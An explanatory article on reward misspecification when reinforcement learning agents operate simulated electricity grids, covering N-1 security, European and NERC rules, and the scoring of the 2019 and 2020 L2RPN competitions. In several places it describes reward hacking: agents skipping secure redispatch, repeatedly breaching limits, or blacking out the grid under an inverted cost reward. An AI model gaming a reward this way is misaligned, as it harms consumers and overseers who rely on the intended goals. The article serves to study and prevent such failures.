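# Reward misspecification when reinforcement learning agents operate electricity grids

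## How grids are run, how agents are trained, and what reward misspecification means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most of a numerical reward. Since 2019, researchers have trained agents to run simulated high-voltage electricity grids, mostly for Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE began that year. Reward misspecification is a gap between the reward an agent learns to maximise and what its designers or users want. People want a grid operator to prevent blackouts and equipment damage, keep bills low and make room for wind and solar power, but the agent's reward is a single number at each step.

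RTE is a transmission system operator, which means it runs a high-voltage grid and is responsible for its security. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), written for the 2020 competitors, describes the problem behind RTE's interest in learning agents. Rearranging a grid's connections is a cheap way to relieve overloaded lines, but there are far too many arrangements to simulate in the time available, so control-room staff rely on experience. That experience becomes less useful as wind and solar power make flows less predictable.

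### What has to stay within limits

A grid operator works within three physical constraints, one of which is heat. Current heats a line in proportion to the square of the current, so 50% more current produces 2.25 times the heat. A hot line expands and sags, and if it sags far enough, the current can jump to the ground. Kelly and colleagues give this as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Each line therefore has a thermal limit. Its loading is the current divided by that limit, so 1.0 means fully loaded. If the current stays too high for too long, protective equipment automatically disconnects the line, according to RTE's *Power Grid 101 notebook*.

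Voltage must also stay within roughly 90% to 110% of its nominal value at every substation. If it falls too far, it can collapse and bring down the system. The last constraint is that power stations must produce as much power as consumers draw at every moment. An imbalance shifts the frequency of the alternating current from its nominal value, which is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. A deviation of about 2 hertz would probably bring down the entire grid.

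In the L2RPN competitions, the simulator handles voltage and balance, and the agents deal with overloaded lines. The results are therefore evidence about how well agents can manage overloads, but little evidence about whether they could control voltage or keep the grid balanced, which are also part of an operator's job.

Overloads are hard to manage because nobody can direct power from a chosen plant to a chosen town. Current divides among all the available paths, with more flowing along those with lower resistance. When one line disconnects, its current shifts to the others, which can overload lines that were within their limits.

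### What the operator can do, and what it costs

Operators steer these flows indirectly. The cheapest way is a topology action: switching a line in or out, or rearranging the connections inside a substation. A substation has two or more busbars, heavy conductors to which lines, generators and consumers connect. Moving some of these connections to another busbar splits one node of the network into two and reroutes the current. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes the cost of such actions as almost nothing. Choosing one is difficult, however, because there are so many. *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (2021) counts more than 70,000 on a simulated grid of 118 substations.

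Redispatch means paying some generators to raise their planned output and others to lower it. This tends to make electricity more expensive, because the market has usually picked the cheaper plants already. Curtailment means ordering wind or solar plants to produce less than the weather allows, so another plant has to supply the missing energy. Load shedding means deliberately disconnecting some consumers to keep the rest of the system running. Operators use it only as a last resort because it disrupts homes and businesses.

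### Three lines and the loss of one

Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, run in parallel from a group of power stations to a city. The city draws 210 MW, so each line carries 70 MW, a loading of 0.7. At a steady voltage, power is proportional to current, so megawatts can stand in for amperes. No line is overloaded and no alarm sounds.

Then lightning takes out one of the three lines. The same 210 MW now divides between the other two, putting 105 MW on each, a loading of 1.05. Unless somebody acts, both trip and the city loses power. If one trips slightly earlier, the last line has to carry all 210 MW, more than twice its rating, and trips as well.

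This is a cascading failure, in which one disconnection stresses other equipment until it disconnects too. Cascades spread in a less orderly way on a meshed network. *Design and implementation of an environment* (2021), which describes an L2RPN simulator, gives an example on a small grid in which a single line goes out, the recalculated flows overload three more, and removing those causes a total outage.

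A grid has N-1 security if it would stay within its limits after losing any single listed component. The three lines meet this standard at 200 MW but not at 210 MW, because two lines can carry only 200 MW between them. To make the city secure, the operator has to take 10 MW off the lines before any failure, for instance by paying a power station inside the city to produce 10 MW more and one outside to produce 10 MW less. A topology action can't help because there is no fourth path. Operators typically follow some version of this standard, and legal security rules define which losses count and what consequences are allowed.

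N-1 security concerns an event that has not happened. At 210 MW every measured loading is 0.7, comfortably below the limit. The weakness appears only when someone calculates what the flows would be with a line missing, so a reward that depends only on the present loadings does not reflect it.

### The learning problem

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each time *t* the grid is in a state *s*, which covers such things as which lines are in service, how much each carries and what every plant produces. The agent takes an action *a*. The grid moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward *r(s, a)*. A policy is a rule that picks the action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

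r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The trainer chooses the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With five-minute steps and γ = 0.99, a reward an hour away keeps 89% of its weight and a reward a day away keeps under 6%. An agent with that setting has little reason to give up reward now to keep the grid secure tomorrow evening, whatever the reward function contains.

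An agent that learns by trial and error cannot practise on a live network. RTE therefore built Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that has served the competitions since 2020 and most later studies. An episode is a run of consecutive five-minute steps, and Grid2Op's documentation gives the order of events within each one:

1. The agent receives an observation of the grid and returns an action.
2. The simulator loads the next values of demand and planned generation from a prepared time series.
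3. It adjusts the generators for any redispatch or curtailment. If their physical limits make this impossible, the episode ends.
4. A solver calculates the power flow on every line. If it finds no solution, the episode ends.
5. Emulated protections check the flows. If they disconnect a line, the calculation goes back to the solver without that line, and this repeats until no more lines drop out.
6. The agent receives the new observation and the reward.

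Under the default settings in Grid2Op's *Parameters*, an agent can reconfigure one substation and switch one line per step. A line can stay above its limit for two steps and trips at the third, a total of fifteen minutes. A line far enough above its limit trips immediately. A line that trips for either reason stays out for ten steps. In the three-line example, the agent would have a few steps after the lightning strike to find a remedy. If it found none, the two surviving lines would trip and the episode would end, because the rules end an episode when any consumer or generator is disconnected. *HUGO* (2024), a study of a topology agent, states that an episode also ends if the grid splits into separate islands.

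This rule penalizes blackouts by an amount that nobody deliberately set. In Grid2Op's formal description, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a finished episode can yield zero from then on, so an agent that causes a blackout loses the rewards it would otherwise have collected. With γ = 0.99, that loss is at most 100 points. This maximum is the same whether the blackout hits a village or half the country, unless the trainer adds a separate penalty. The rule also counts load shedding, the human operator's last resort, as failure in the standard game.

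### What the operator wants, what the competition scores, what the agent learns from

It is easy to run these together, since all of them get called the objective.

Operators want a secure grid at low cost. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes the primary aim as keeping the grid in operation and the secondary aim as limiting the costs of power losses and congestion. No formula captures everything operators want, and they would probably disagree with each other about some of the trade-offs.

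Organisers use the competition score to rank finished agents. It is their attempt to express the operator's aims in quantities the simulator can compute.

The training reward is the number an agent receives at each step while it learns. Each team chooses its own, and it need not resemble the score. Kelly and colleagues told competitors that the reward should generally reflect the score but that a hand-crafted one might work better in practice. One reason is that an agent rewarded only at the end of a long episode has trouble learning which of its actions led to the outcome. However, a more detailed reward does not always help. In *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), agents that planned with a tree search learned faster and performed better at the end of training with a simple survival reward than with more elaborate rewards for line loading.

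A training reward that differs from the competition score is not necessarily misspecified. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward as misspecified when the policy it leads to does not meet the user's expectations. A reward for survival alone might pass this test if the agent it produces also runs the grid securely and cheaply. A reward that matches the competition score exactly can still fail, because it omits everything the score omits.

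### Three ways a reward can be wrong

The three lines can illustrate two of the errors. Suppose that moving 10 MW of generation into the city costs an extra €60 per megawatt-hour, or €600 an hour. (The prices and probabilities here are invented.)

The reward has no term for what happens after a fault. It deducts the cost of redispatch and penalises any line loaded above 1.0, so it deducts nothing at 210 MW and €600 an hour at 200 MW. An agent that learns this reward perfectly will therefore stay at 210 MW, which leaves the city one fault away from a blackout.

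**A wrong weight.** Now the designer adds a penalty for blackouts, and the simulator produces a fault on one of the lines once in 10,000 hours on average. If we ignore discounting and any rescue after the fault, redispatch is worth its €600 an hour only if the penalty exceeds €6 million. If the designer sets the penalty at €1 million but the real damage would be €20 million, the reward includes blackouts but gives them too little weight. The agent therefore skips redispatch, which saves €600 an hour but exposes the city to an expected loss of €2,000 an hour.

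Security is laborious to compute, so a designer might reward low line loading instead, but this can favour a less secure grid. Suppose a town draws 120 MW, and the agent can switch its supply between one line rated at 300 MW and two lines rated at 130 MW each. The single line has a loading of 0.40 and the pair about 0.46, so the single line earns the higher reward. But the town loses its supply if that line fails, whereas if one of the pair fails, the other can carry the full 120 MW at a loading of 0.92.

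Such proxies are usually sensible. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one over the states and actions of some base policy, meaning an existing way of behaving. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves a lower true reward than the base policy did. On a grid, the natural base policy is what human operators do today. Low loading and security plausibly go together under their habits, but an agent that searches thousands of unfamiliar topologies can reach states where they no longer do. Low loading is also only a means of maintaining the power supply. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which even a small reward for an intermediate goal makes the best policy stay at that goal and never go on to the final one.

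The best-known experiments on such errors come from outside the power sector. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine faulty rewards in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and insulin dosing. In five cases the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell abruptly. Laidlaw and colleagues later avoided the collapse in three of these simulations by penalising agents for straying from the situations that arise under a base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained agents against the worst true reward compatible with the proxy. Greater capability does not always widen the gap between the proxy and the true reward. Among the coding agents in *SpecBench* (2026), stronger models showed less reward hacking, though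 all showed some.

### Bad simulators and bad learners

An agent can also fail on a grid when nothing is wrong with its reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Making and Control in Power Systems* (Chen, Qu and colleagues, 2021) divides the model behind a learning problem into the reward function and the transition probabilities. Reward misspecification is a fault in the reward function, whereas an inaccurate simulator has faulty transitions, which teach the agent the wrong consequences of its actions. A similar problem occurs on a small scale in Grid2Op, where agents can test an action on a forecast of the next step, but the forecast can be wrong. If it shows a line's loading at 0.98 and the actual loading is 1.02, a better reward would not have helped.

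The agent may also have learned badly, so that its policy earns less reward than is possible in the simulator. If another known policy earns more training reward, the agent has not learned its task. If the agent earns a high reward but runs the simulated grid in a way no operator would accept, the reward is suspect. If it meets operators' standards in simulation but performs badly on real equipment, the simulator is probably inaccurate.

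The boundary between a flaw in the reward and a flaw in the simulator is not always clear, as N-1 security shows. van der Sar and colleagues describe the basic rules of the game as N-0, meaning that they anticipate no loss of a component. In a simulator where lines never fail without warning, an agent trained purely to survive could run the three lines at 210 MW indefinitely without losing any reward. One could call that a missing term in the reward or a missing danger in the simulator. Organisers of later competitions took the second view and added an opponent, a part of the simulator that disconnects lines without warning. A reward term for N-1 security penalises the insecure state whether or not a fault follows, whereas an agent trained against an opponent learns caution only about the lines the opponent attacks, and only to the extent that caution increases its reward, given the frequency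 of attacks and the penalty for a blackout.

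## Security rules that a reward would have to reflect

An agent's designer can choose whether to include N-1 security in the reward, but a transmission system operator is legally required to keep its grid secure. In the European Union, the main law is the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which is binding even though it is known as the System Operation Guideline. The Commission amended it in 2021 to match newer electricity-market law, and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, proposed further changes in its *Amended SO Regulation* (2025).

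The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the equivalent standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes them mandatory in the United States. The two most relevant here are *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon*, which governs how limits are set, and *Transmission Operations*, which governs what operators do about them. The current versions took effect on 1 April 2024, according to the *CMEP April 2024 Update Letter* (2024) from ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that monitors compliance.

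### Secure now, and secure after a fault

The European guideline defines five states for a grid. In the normal state, flows, voltages and frequency are within limits and would stay there after any contingency on the operator's list, once the operator had used the available remedies. A contingency is the loss of a component, such as a line or a generator. In the alert state, everything is still within limits, but at least one listed contingency would break them even after those remedies. A shortage of reserves or a lasting frequency deviation also puts the grid in the alert state. The grid enters the emergency state when it breaks a limit, and the blackout state when the operator's area loses more than half its demand or has no voltage for three minutes. The fifth state, restoration, covers the recovery.

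European operators have to test their grid against the list at least every 15 minutes, and NERC requires a similar assessment at least every 30 minutes. Those intervals suit people who change the grid occasionally, but an agent that acts every five minutes could rearrange it three times between European checks and six times between NERC ones, so its actions would need their own checks.

The list of failures can change from day to day. European operators include the loss of any single line or generator that could endanger their area. They add multiple failures with a common cause, such as the collapse of a pylon that carries two circuits, if the impact would be high or if the weather makes the event much more likely. They leave out unrelated failures that happen to coincide. NERC's minimum list covers generators, transmission circuits, transformers, the shunt devices that support voltage,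 and single poles of direct-current links. An opponent that only disconnects lines therefore gives an agent no practice with the loss of a power station.

The three-line example, in which each line had a single rating of 100 MW, becomes more complicated when the operator has remedies. Suppose each line can carry 110 MW for 20 minutes without damage, and a power station in the city can raise its output by 10 MW in ten minutes. At a total flow of 210 MW, losing one line puts 105 MW on each of the other two. The operator has 20 minutes to act and needs only ten, so the grid is in the normal state and nobody has to pay €600 an hour for redispatch in advance. If the power station needs 40 minutes to start, the same flows put the grid in the alert state.

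N-1 security therefore depends on what the operator could do next as well as on the flows. Written as a constraint on an action *a* in state *s*, it requires that for every contingency *k* on the list there is a remedy *u* that the operator can complete in time, such that for every line:

flow(s, a, k) ≤ temporary limit, and flow(s, a, k, u) ≤ permanent limit

A learning system could use this rule as a constraint, or as a test that rules out any action leading to an insecure state. Checking the rule takes a lot of computation, because a grid with 200 lines needs 200 extra power-flow calculations to test the loss of each one. Testing 70,000 candidate topology actions that way takes 14 million calculations, not counting any search for remedies.

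European operators also don't have to meet the N-1 criterion at all times. The guideline exempts them during switching sequences and while they prepare and carry out a remedy. Unless a member state decides otherwise, it also exempts them when the consequences would stay local, so they don't have to pay for a remedy. Under the European text alone, an operator could leave the city in the example exposed if its blackout could not spread beyond the operator's own area. NERC's performance framework has no exception for local effects. A reward with one fixed penalty for every N-1 violation would be stricter than European law in some cases and, if the penalty were small, too weak in others.

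### Limits with and without a time allowance

Few of the limits are absolute, but those on short-circuit current come close. The guideline allows operators to exceed them only during switching sequences. When an operator joins two busbars, more current can flow into a fault, possibly more than a circuit breaker can interrupt. An ordinary power-flow calculation doesn't produce these currents, so a simulator needs a separate fault-current calculation. The natural way to apply the limits to an agent is to forbid it from choosing a topology whose fault currents exceed the breakers' capability.

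Thermal limits are more flexible. European operators define "transitory admissible overloads", which equipment can carry for a limited period without damage. NERC distinguishes normal ratings from emergency ratings, each with a stated duration. Before any fault, operators may use an emergency rating only if they could bring the flow back to normal within that duration. After a single contingency, the flow must never exceed the highest emergency rating.

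Suppose a line with a normal rating of 100 MW and a 20-minute rating of 115 MW is carrying 115 MW. If redispatch can reduce the flow by 1 MW a minute, the overload ends in 15 minutes and the operator may use the higher rating. At half that rate, it takes 30 minutes, so the same flow is a breach. A reward that applies a fixed penalty for each time step above the normal rating treats both cases the same at the start. Grid2Op's default rule limits how long an overload can last, but it uses the same limit for every line, while real limits depend on the equipment and the size of the overload.

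The guideline requires operators in continental Europe to try to keep the steady voltage at connection points between 300 and 400 kilovolts within 0.90 to 1.05 times its nominal value, or 360 to 420 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt base. Between 110 and 300 kilovolts, the upper limit is 1.118 times nominal. Operators can agree wider ranges for limited periods with the power stations and networks connected to them. NERC's standard lets each reliability coordinator, a body that oversees the grid across several operators' areas, choose the figures. It requires both normal and emergency limits, and forbids setting a limit below the voltage at which relays automatically cut off consumers.

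The frequency rules combine time limits on individual deviations with an annual allowance. Continental Europe's standard range is 50 millihertz either side of 50 hertz. The system goes on alert if the deviation exceeds 100 millihertz for more than five minutes or 50 millihertz for more than 15 minutes. A steady deviation above 200 millihertz is an emergency. The target for the whole interconnected system is to spend no more than 15,000 minutes a year outside the standard range, just under 3% of the time. This allowance fits a constrained Markov decision process, a learning problem that limits running totals tracked separately from the reward. A yearly total can't capture the time limits, because many short, harmless deviations can add up to as many minutes as one long one. The state that the agent observes therefore also has to include how long the current deviation has lasted.

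### Thirty minutes from a cascade

NERC defines an interconnection reliability operating limit as one whose breach could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation of the grid or cascading failure. Its operations standard prohibits operators from exceeding such a limit continuously for longer than the maximum time set for that limit, which is never more than 30 minutes. The standard sets no universal deadline for ending breaches of ordinary operating limits, but operators must start their plan for relieving a breach once their monitoring identifies it. If two sources give different values for a limit, operators must use the stricter one.

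Regulators have argued over whether operators may exceed a cascade-related limit for up to 30 minutes when nothing has failed. In its *Order on Rehearing and Clarification* (2008), FERC described two readings of an earlier standard. The first allowed this in ordinary operation, which can leave the grid one contingency away from a cascade. The second allowed it only after a contingency, so the grid would normally be two contingencies away. A council of grid operators objected that an absolute prohibition would force them to hold back capacity and would raise congestion costs. FERC thought the second, more cautious reading might be appropriate, but ruled that following the first was not a violation while FERC waited for a survey of operators' practice.

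The order also described "drifting in and out" of these limits, meaning repeated breaches that each last less than 30 minutes. An agent could learn to do this if running above the limit saves money and its only constraint is that no breach may last more than 30 minutes. Its best policy may then be to spend 25 minutes above the limit, five below, and repeat. That policy satisfies the time limit in the current standard but conflicts with the separate duty to start relieving a breach. A designer would have to encode both, for instance by adding a limit on total time in breach or forbidding actions that cause a breach when no component has failed.

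### Cost comes after security

The European Commission's guideline makes operators responsible for trying to keep the grid in the normal state. They have to use the most effective and economically efficient remedies, and to wait as long as the situation safely allows, since a remedy ordered early may turn out to be unnecessary. They also have to favor remedies that leave the most capacity for trade between market zones, and to consider the risks of each one, such as a failure or short circuit caused by switching. A topology action has no fuel cost but still carries this risk, so a reward that does not penalize switching leaves the risk out.

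NERC accepts planned manual load shedding only after operators have made all other available adjustments. When operators set stability limits, NERC also doesn't let them count on the automatic schemes that cut off consumers at low frequency or voltage after a fault, even if doing so would let a corridor carry more power.

For a learning agent, this suggests two stages. A check first removes the actions that would leave the grid insecure, and the reward then favours the cheapest of the rest. The agent may shed load only if no other remedy is adequate. The check also needs a fallback, because a bad enough fault may leave no secure action. The agent then has to choose the action that returns the grid to a secure state soonest.

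Many designers would find it simpler to put everything into one number:

reward = −(cost of remedies) − λ × (size of violation)

The weight λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty for a violation. For any finite λ, a large enough cost saving outweighs that penalty. A very high λ reduces this problem, but it can also make ordinary cost differences so small by comparison that the agent learns little about them.

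### What a blackout is worth in euros

A more principled way to choose the weight is to use the value of lost load, the money value of a megawatt-hour that consumers wanted but did not receive. Economists estimate it by asking households and firms what they would pay to avoid an outage, or by working out how much production an outage would stop. It varies with who loses power, when and for how long. It helps planners decide, for example, whether a new line is worth building.

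In a reward, though, it puts blackouts and fuel bills in the same currency, so a low enough probability makes any finite damage acceptable.

The figures in this example are illustrative. If a certain line fails, it triggers a cascade that is too fast to stop, cuts off 1,000 MW of demand for five hours and spreads into a neighbouring country's grid. At a value of lost load of €10,000 per megawatt-hour, the damage is €50 million. The line fails once in 50,000 hours on average, so the expected damage is €1,000 an hour. Preventing the cascade requires 50 MW of redispatch at an extra €60 per megawatt-hour, or €3,000 an hour.

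An agent that minimises average cost will leave the risk in place and save a net €2,000 an hour. If these conditions occur for 500 hours a year, it saves €1.5 million in redispatch costs and adds €0.5 million in expected damage, with a blackout about once a century. But the line is on the contingency list, no remedy is available in time and the disturbance would cross a border, so the grid is in the alert state under the European guideline. The operator must then restore N-1 security as soon as possible.

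The agent makes this choice even if €10,000 is exactly what consumers lose. A price above €30,000 would reverse it, but if the line failed a tenth as often, the price would have to exceed €300,000. No single price reproduces the rule in every case, because under the guideline probability matters mainly when operators decide which events to list. A low probability doesn't excuse them from preparing for a listed event.

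On these figures the rule costs three times what it saves, so one could argue that it is wasteful and the agent is right. The main argument for the rule is that nobody knows a particular line's failure rate that precisely. If the line fails once in 10,000 hours, the expected damage is €5,000 an hour and redispatch is cheaper. The neighbouring country would also suffer part of the damage without sharing the savings from avoiding redispatch. People can reasonably disagree about how much such caution is worth, but an operator bound by the rule wants an agent that follows it, so the average-cost reward is misspecified for that operator.

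An agent trained for 20,000 simulated hours in these conditions has about a two-in-three chance of never encountering the fault. It would then have no experience of the blackout, however large a penalty the designer set for it. Adding an opponent that attacks the line once in 500 hours solves this. It also raises the expected damage to €100,000 an hour, so the agent will choose redispatch. Raising the attack frequency therefore acts much like raising the blackout penalty, which designers may not realise.

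### A checklist for the cases

| Requirement | Kind of rule | Form for an agent | Question for each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal limits | Timed allowance below an absolute ceiling | Constraint with a timer | Does the permitted overload depend on its size and on how soon the agent can end it? |
| N-1 security | Required, with exceptions for switching, remedies under way and, in the EU, local effects | Constraint, or a check that forbids insecure actions | Does anything test the loss of components that have not failed, including generators? |
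| Voltage | Range, sometimes wider for a limited time | Constraint with a timer | Does leaving the range have any consequence for the agent? |
| Frequency | Timed deviations and an annual allowance | Timers and a limit on total minutes | Does the agent affect frequency, or does the simulator keep it steady? |
| Switching limits | Nearly absolute for short-circuit current; other switching risks are weighed | Forbidden actions and a cost per operation | Is switching free, and are the limits physical or only rules of the game? |
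| Recovery time | As soon as possible, and within 30 minutes for NERC's cascade-related limits | Deadline and a limit on repeated breaches | Does the agent have to restore security after a fault, or only survive? |
| Cost | Weighed among adequate remedies | Reward term | Can savings make up for a breach of security? |

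## The 2019 and 2020 RTE competitions: scoring spare capacity, then operating cost

RTE's 2019 competition scored agents on how much spare capacity was left on the lines, and its 2020 competition scored them on operating cost. In practice, both scores depended mainly on whether an agent avoided a blackout, and neither required the grid to be N-1 secure.

### 2019: room left on the lines

The first competition ran for six weeks from May 2019 on a simulated grid with 14 substations. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) lists the grid's other parts as 20 lines, 11 loads and 5 generators. Agents could switch lines and reconfigure substations but couldn't redispatch generators.

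The organisers, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, define a line's margin as the unused share of its thermal limit, or zero if the line is overloaded. The score for one time step adds up a function of the margin over all lines:

margin = max(0, 1 − loading)

step score = sum over all lines of 1 − (1 − margin)²

For a line within its limit, this simplifies to 1 − loading². Reducing a line's loading from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.17 to the score, while going from 0.3 to 0.2 adds only 0.05. The organisers wanted this difference because busy lines are the first to become bottlenecks. Energy losses also grow with the square of the current, so a grid with a high score tends to waste less power.

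An agent scored zero for any step in which it took an illegal action, and zero for the whole scenario if there was a blackout, even in the last five minutes.

Lines never failed without warning or went out for maintenance, because the organisers expected such events to make so small a grid impossible to run. The score therefore measured spare capacity on an intact grid. In the earlier example of three lines to the city, a flow of 210 MW scores 1.53, while a flow of 200 MW, the highest that is N-1 secure, scores 1.67. The secure grid scores higher only because its lines are less loaded, since the score includes no bonus for N-1 security.

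The published formula can even favour the less secure grid. A disconnected line carries no current, so it earns the full 1 point for spare capacity. In the earlier example, a town draws 120 MW through either one 300 MW line or two 130 MW lines. Using the single line scores 2.84, including 2 points for the disconnected pair, while using the pair scores 2.57. On a real meshed grid, disconnecting a line usually pushes current onto others, which would offset some of this advantage.

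Only three entries finished all ten test scenarios, and two of them came from the same team, Geirina. To see how much agents could still improve, Marot and colleagues built an "oracle" that knew each scenario in advance. They ran thousands of topologies in parallel and calculated the best permitted route between them. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and the oracle scores 100, Geirina's winning agent averaged 72. The oracle changed the grid every two or three steps, whereas most agents acted rarely. According to the organisers, this was because a single blackout could lose a team the competition, so teams concentrated on survival.

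### 2020: losses, redispatch and blackouts in money

Two competitions followed in 2020, each named after an AI conference. CodaLab's *L2RPN WCCI 2020 Competition* (2020) opened in May. Its grid had 36 substations and planned maintenance, but agents still could not use redispatch. The NeurIPS competition opened in July and allowed redispatch. Its robustness track added an opponent on a 36-substation grid, and its adaptability track used 118 substations and varied the share of renewable energy.

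CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020) sets out the cost that agents had to keep down. While the grid is running, each step costs:

(energy lost + 2 × energy redispatched) × price

The factor of 2 is there because the operator pays both the generator that produces more and the one that produces less. After a blackout, every remaining step of the scenario costs:

demand × price × β, with β greater than 1

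The rules do not specify β, but it is effectively 12 in Grid2Op's published scoring code. At each five-minute step, the code multiplies demand in megawatts by a price per megawatt-hour without dividing by the twelve steps in an hour.

The organisers then converted the total cost into a score by drawing straight lines between four reference points:

- −100 for a blackout from the very start.
- 0 for the cost of the do-nothing agent.
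- 80 for completing the scenario with ordinary losses. The reference is an imaginary controller that reconnects lines after maintenance, on a grid where overloaded lines never trip.
- 100 for completing it with losses 20% lower than that.

If the do-nothing agent can complete a scenario, the 80-point mark no longer applies and an agent can earn points only by lowering costs. This rule confused even experienced entrants. In *0 Score Issue* (djmax008, 2020), a forum thread for a practice competition, an entrant asked why an agent that had survived an entire scenario scored zero. An organiser replied that the agent had done no better than doing nothing.

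### One week, from cost to score

As an invented example, suppose demand is a constant 1,000 MW, losses are 20 MW and electricity costs €60 per megawatt-hour. A week has 2,016 steps. Each step with the grid running costs €100 in losses, and each step after a blackout costs €60,000. The do-nothing agent fails after 504 steps, a quarter of the way through the week.

| Outcome | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
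| Blackout from the start | €120,960,000 | −100 |
| Do-nothing agent, blackout after 504 steps | €90,770,400 | 0 |
| Agent A, blackout after 1,512 steps | €30,391,200 | 53.3 |
| Agent B, completes the week with €50,000 of redispatch | €251,600 | 79.96 |
| Completes the week with ordinary losses | €201,600 | 80 |
| Completes the week with 20% lower losses | €161,280 | 100 |

Agent A's score comes from the line between 0 and 80:

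80 × (90,770,400 − 30,391,200) / (90,770,400 − 201,600) = 53.3

Agent A survived for two-thirds of the time between the do-nothing agent's failure and the end of the week, and gets two-thirds of the 80 points. Losses and redispatch hardly affect this part of the scale. Agent B spent 25% more than the 80-point reference and lost only 0.04 points. A point is worth about €1.1 million below 80 and about €2,000 above it. The score is therefore close to a measure of survival time for agents that fail before the end of the scenario, and ordinary operating cost matters much only once an agent can complete it.

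The blackout charge, like the rewards an agent forfeits when an episode ends, does not depend on how many consumers lose power. It covers the whole grid's demand until the end of the week, even if the agent has cut off only one village. According to the rules on CodaLab, real grids recover from blackouts, but the organisers left this out for simplicity.

Small differences in survival time could also affect the score too much. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), a review of the NeurIPS competition, reports that agents sometimes lost up to 20 points over a few time steps around the zero mark, which depends on how long the do-nothing agent survives. If the do-nothing agent lasts only 30 steps, the range from −100 to 0 covers two and a half hours. An agent that fails six steps earlier scores about −20, while one that lasts six steps longer would earn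 about a quarter of a point.

### The NeurIPS 2020 results

More than 300 people took part in the NeurIPS competition, and 64 teams appeared on the leaderboard. The organisers ranked agents by their average score over 24 hidden week-long scenarios, two for each month of the year. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with 59.26 for robustness and 51.06 for adaptability. The runners-up scored 46.89 and 49.32.

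Baidu's agent learned from a training reward that counted only how long the agent survived. Its win in a competition about operating cost is less surprising given how little cost affects scores below 80.

All the leading agents failed on nine of the 24 robustness scenarios. Completing the other 15 at 80 points each gives an average of 50, so at least nine of Baidu's 59 points came from weeks that ended in a blackout. Marot and colleagues judged that four of the nine had looked difficult but feasible with topology actions alone. Three more would have needed redispatch as well, and two looked nearly impossible without tools such as voltage control or load shedding, which agents didn't have.

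In one scenario, the opponent disconnected a very high-voltage line at six in the morning. The agent responded with 20 changes in four hours, some in sequences that the organisers thought too complex for people to work out. Later in the same scenario, it failed after another attack that they thought a human could probably have handled.

Learning wasn't always necessary to do well. The runner-up for adaptability used an expert system that simulated a fixed list of 200 topology actions and picked from them. Every top-ten team also tested candidate actions in the simulator before choosing one, so the results are weak evidence of how well a learned policy would do without that check.

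### Why nobody earned the last 20 points

After completing a scenario, no team earned the points for reducing losses. Marot and colleagues wondered whether the task was too difficult or the incentive too weak.

The incentive looks substantial on the announced scale. An agent that completed 15 scenarios and cut losses by 20% in all of them would gain 12.5 points on average, roughly the gap between first and second place in the robustness track. The gap in the adaptability track was 1.74 points, and cutting losses by about 3% would have closed it.

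But trying to save energy puts survival at risk, because every extra topology change can go wrong. Suppose more active switching cuts losses by 5%, which earns 5 points, and a blackout would lose 50 points. The switching is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a blackout by less than 10 percentage points. Teams that were still failing a third of their scenarios had good reason to work on those failures first.

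The real incentive may also have been weaker than the organisers announced. Grid2Op's published scoring code should calculate losses by subtracting consumption from production, but it uses the consumption data for both. The losses therefore come out as zero, and an agent would need to reach zero cost to score 100. Under that code, a 20% saving raises the score from 80 to 84 instead of 100. The code was released later, so the competition server may have run a different version in 2020.

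There is also some evidence that the task was difficult. The CodaLab page warned that a 20% saving was probably out of reach in most scenarios. The 2019 oracle found much better topologies than the agents did, but it knew the future and could compare thousands of options.

Smaller savings seem to have been possible. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, reran several agents on the WCCI competition, which had no opponent. The agent lujixiang scored highest, with 73.73, even though it failed a scenario. Omnes et al. attribute its high score to better management of energy losses.

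Both causes probably mattered, at different stages. The risk of a blackout gave teams a reason not to try. Most of them also used a rule that kept the agent from acting unless a line was close to its limit, which ruled out the continuous adjustments that the oracle made. It is still unclear whether an agent that did try could have reached 20%. A fair test would be to train an agent that already survives reliably to reduce losses as well.

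### Why the cost makes a bad training reward

According to Grid2Op's documentation, the function that computes the cost of each step "must not" serve as a reward. The most basic reason is that agents maximise rewards, whereas the cost should be as low as possible. An agent trained on the raw number would get a higher reward by wasting energy and ordering unnecessary redispatch.

Reversing the sign creates a worse problem. The function includes the cost of running the grid but not the charge for a blackout, which the scoring code adds after the episode. In the example above, the reward would be −€100 for each step of normal operation and −€201,600 for the full week. A blackout ends the episode and stops the losses, so the best policy would be to black out the grid immediately.

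A designer could add the blackout charge to the reward, but at €60,000 a step it would make the €100 of losses negligible. The documentation also warns that the function is unscaled, and large, uneven rewards can make training unstable. It suggests another of Grid2Op's built-in rewards as the closest substitute.

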